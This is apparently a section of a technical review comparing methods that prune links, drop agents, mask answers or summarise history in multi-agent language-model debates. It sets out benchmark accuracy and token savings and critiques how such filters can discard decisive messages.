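### Cutting links and removing agents

S²-MAD filters each message separately, whereas AgentPrune, the method in *Cut the Crap*, sets up a network of links between agents in advance and uses it for every later question. Some links carry messages within a round, between agents that speak in turn, and others carry messages from one round to the next.

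Software gives every link between agents a weight and draws random networks in which links with higher weights are more likely to appear. The agents answer practice questions on each network. Links in high-scoring networks gain weight, while a penalty favours simple patterns of connection. The software then deletes the links with the lowest weights. For short questions, five or ten practice questions are enough.

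In an experiment that preceded AgentPrune, randomly deleting 10% to 30% of the links among four GPT-3.5 agents raised accuracy on academic questions by up to 2.83 points. We can therefore conclude that a learned filter selects useful messages only if it beats random deletion as well as the full network.

The researchers then added AgentPrune to two existing systems, each with five GPT-4 agents:

| System and benchmark | % correct, before → after | Input tokens saved |
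|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, academic subjects | 82.13 → 82.78 | 28% |
| AutoGen, programming | 85.41 → 86.65 | 36% |
| AutoGen, grade-school mathematics | 90.06 → 92.85 | 12% |
| GPTSwarm, academic subjects | 83.98 → 83.05 | 68% |
| GPTSwarm, programming | 84.49 → 84.96 | 73% |
| GPTSwarm, grade-school mathematics | 89.74 → 90.58 | 75% |

The savings in this table are calculated from the published token counts. The paper lists savings of 40% for AutoGen and 61% for GPTSwarm on grade-school mathematics, which don't match those counts. Another table in the paper lists GPTSwarm's accuracy on programming before pruning as 88.49%. If that figure is right, pruning lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

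Pruning also limits the damage from a corrupted agent. When the researchers tampered with agents' instructions, the pruned team scored 83.9% on academic questions, compared with 78.4% for a fully connected team.

*AgentDropout* also removes whole agents, and it can remove different ones in different rounds. A planner might speak in the first round and a checker only in the second. The method first trains the weights of the links within each round and drops the agents whose incoming and outgoing links have the lowest total weight. It then resets the weights, trains them again and cuts the weakest remaining links. A few dozen practice questions are enough for both steps.

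| Average over six benchmarks, % correct | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 64.16 | 88.99 | 91.06 |
| Full team, several rounds | 65.72 | 90.76 | 92.69 |
| AgentPrune | 66.51 | 90.81 | 93.25 |
| AgentDropout | 68.70 | 91.58 | 93.72 |

AgentDropout's headline gain of 1.14 points is its average improvement over AgentPrune. The gain shrinks from 2.19 points with the weakest model to 0.47 with the strongest. AgentDropout used 21.6% fewer input tokens and 18.4% fewer output tokens than earlier methods.

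Both methods judge a link or an agent by its average usefulness on a few practice questions. Suppose a safety specialist catches a fatal mistake on one question in 20 and has nothing to add on the rest. A practice set of ten questions has about a 60% chance of containing no such case (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the specialist will then look redundant. This risk is greater for more specialised agents.

### Hiding doubtful answers

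The memory masking method of Tian and colleagues, posted in March 2026, filters earlier answers by their content. Between rounds, an agent labels each earlier answer as right, wrong or uncertain, and the wrong ones are hidden from the next round. A stricter version also hides the uncertain ones. Another version skips the labels and keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. Low perplexity suggests that the model was confident.

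Tian and colleagues justify masking with a simple model. If an agent reads N wrong answers, its probability of answering correctly is

e^(−αN),

where a smaller α means an agent that is harder to mislead. With α = 0.3, the probability is 74% after reading one wrong answer and 41% after three. But only wrong answers enter the formula, so hiding a right one costs nothing. An agent that reads no answers at all would always be right, although the same model gives agents a lower chance in the first round, when they have read nothing. The theory therefore assumes away the main risk of a filter.

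In the main experiments, three agents debated for two rounds, and the voting baseline used six separate answers. These are some of the results:

| Model and benchmark, % correct | Vote | Debate | Masking by judgment | Masking by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grade-school mathematics | 83.6 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 82.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 |
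| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, academic subjects | 41.4 | 34.2 | 35.0 | 37.0 |

Masking's best result is the nine-point gain on competition mathematics, but most of that gain only recovers accuracy lost in the debate. A single answer scored 77.8%, debate lowered that to 71.2%, and masking by perplexity raised it to 80.2%, still below the vote. On grade-school problems, where debate had helped, masking slightly lowered the score. Each score is an average over five samples of 100 questions, with standard deviations of two to five points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

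Hiding uncertain answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on competition mathematics from 71.2% to 81.4%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 56.8% to 54.8%. A developer would therefore have to test the rule for each model.

Judging the answers usually added 13% to 41% to the token count, because agents have to read everything before deciding what to hide. Masking by perplexity cut it by about a third.

Tian and colleagues tested masking, which could stop errors from spreading, in debates of up to ten rounds. Their experiments don't show a case where it made useless extra rounds useful. Qwen2.5-7B generally improved with more rounds, with or without masking. DeepSeek-Math-7B tended to get worse as rounds were added, even with masking.

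With Qwen2.5-7B, a fixed layout that ignores content did about as well as masking messages by judgment. In teams of six where each agent read only two others, the fixed layout scored 94.2% on grade-school problems and 59.2% on competition mathematics, compared with 93.6% and 60.8% for masking. As with random pruning, much of the benefit may come from reading fewer messages.

### Who speaks and who summarises

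Wang and colleagues tested the handling of discussion history separately from speaking order, using teams of GPT-4o agents on two tasks. In the first, each agent had one piece of evidence about a factual claim, and only some of the pieces were relevant. In the second, each agent had a different part of a hospital record, and the team had to predict where the patient would go after discharge, or whether the patient had died.

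The teams without a leader read the log of the previous round, with or without their own running summaries of earlier ones:

| Order of speaking, % correct | Fact-checking, last round only | With summaries | Hospital, last round only | With summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 49.3 | 81.4 | 50.7 | 46.2 |
| In a set order | 70.4 | 84.4 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| In random order | 68.8 | 77.9 | 45.2 | 46.7 |

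Summaries improved fact-checking by 9 to 32 points. Agents with summaries saw at least as much of the last round as agents without them, and they also had a record of earlier rounds. A likely explanation is that, without this record, relevant evidence was lost once a round passed in which no agent repeated it. Dropping old messages saves tokens, but here it also seems to have removed evidence the team needed.

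In the hospital task, the order of speaking mattered more. A set order scored 12 to 13 points higher than a random one. The researchers chose that order, and it may have put the best-informed agent in a good position to influence the rest.

A team whose instructor chose the speakers, summarised the discussion and made the decision scored 86.9% on fact-checking when the other agents spoke all at once, and 85.4% when they took turns. The best leaderless team in the table scored 84.4%. The instructor's main advantage was lower token use, with about 2,600 tokens when the others spoke all at once, compared with 17,700 for the leaderless team. Because the instructor does several jobs, the experiment can't show which of them reduced token use.

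Letting agents choose whom to address was much less efficient. In the hospital task, this approach took almost ten rounds on average, used 348,000 input tokens and reached 50.8% accuracy.

On both tasks, a single agent did better than every team. In fact-checking, one agent that read all the evidence scored 90.5% with 283 input tokens. In the hospital task, an agent with only the summary of the patient's stay scored 60.8%, while an agent with the whole record scored 57.8%. The rest of the record seems to have diluted the useful part, even with no other agents in the discussion. But a developer has to know which part is useful before removing the rest.

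### Losing the message that mattered

Every filter in this section can discard a decisive message, and gains on other questions can offset the loss in average accuracy. A researcher has to run each question with and without the filter to find the answers it made wrong. Restoring the discarded messages one at a time would then show which ones mattered.

None of these studies counts the useful messages lost. Zeng and colleagues come closest by switching off only the filter and measuring a net loss of two points. Wang and colleagues measure the net effect of different ways of handling history. Tian and colleagues check how often masking removed all the wrong answers or left mostly right ones, but they don't report how often it hid a right answer. *Cut the Crap* and *AgentDropout* report tokens and average accuracy.

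Liu and colleagues give an example of a loss in which the team has to name a city from two clues: its university is the oldest in any English-speaking country, and one of its rivers has the same name as a US state. An outdated record about Cambridge gets a high relevance score and uses up part of the searcher's budget, so a record about the Ohio River no longer fits and the team can't finish its answer. The mechanism is the same as with the paint note. The example is awkward, though, because the missing record places the river in Oxford, Ohio, while the university is in Oxford, England, so even the run that Liu and colleagues present as successful combines facts about two different towns.

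RCR-Router's training may make it more likely to miss unusual facts. The relevance network learns from records that agents used in successful runs. An unused record counts as probably irrelevant if its meaning was far from that of every useful record in the round. If the agents in the training runs overlooked facts like the supply truck in the evacuation task, the router would learn to hide them. Hidden records stay in the shared memory, so a later round can bring them back, but RCR-Router runs only one round by default.

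A safer design would show each agent the material selected for it and a short index of everything left out, and let it ask for more. The index would use some tokens, and the agent would have to recognise what it was missing. In Chu and Shen's test with the error code and the manual, asking for the matching entry worked better than having the other agent guess what to send, which supports this design.
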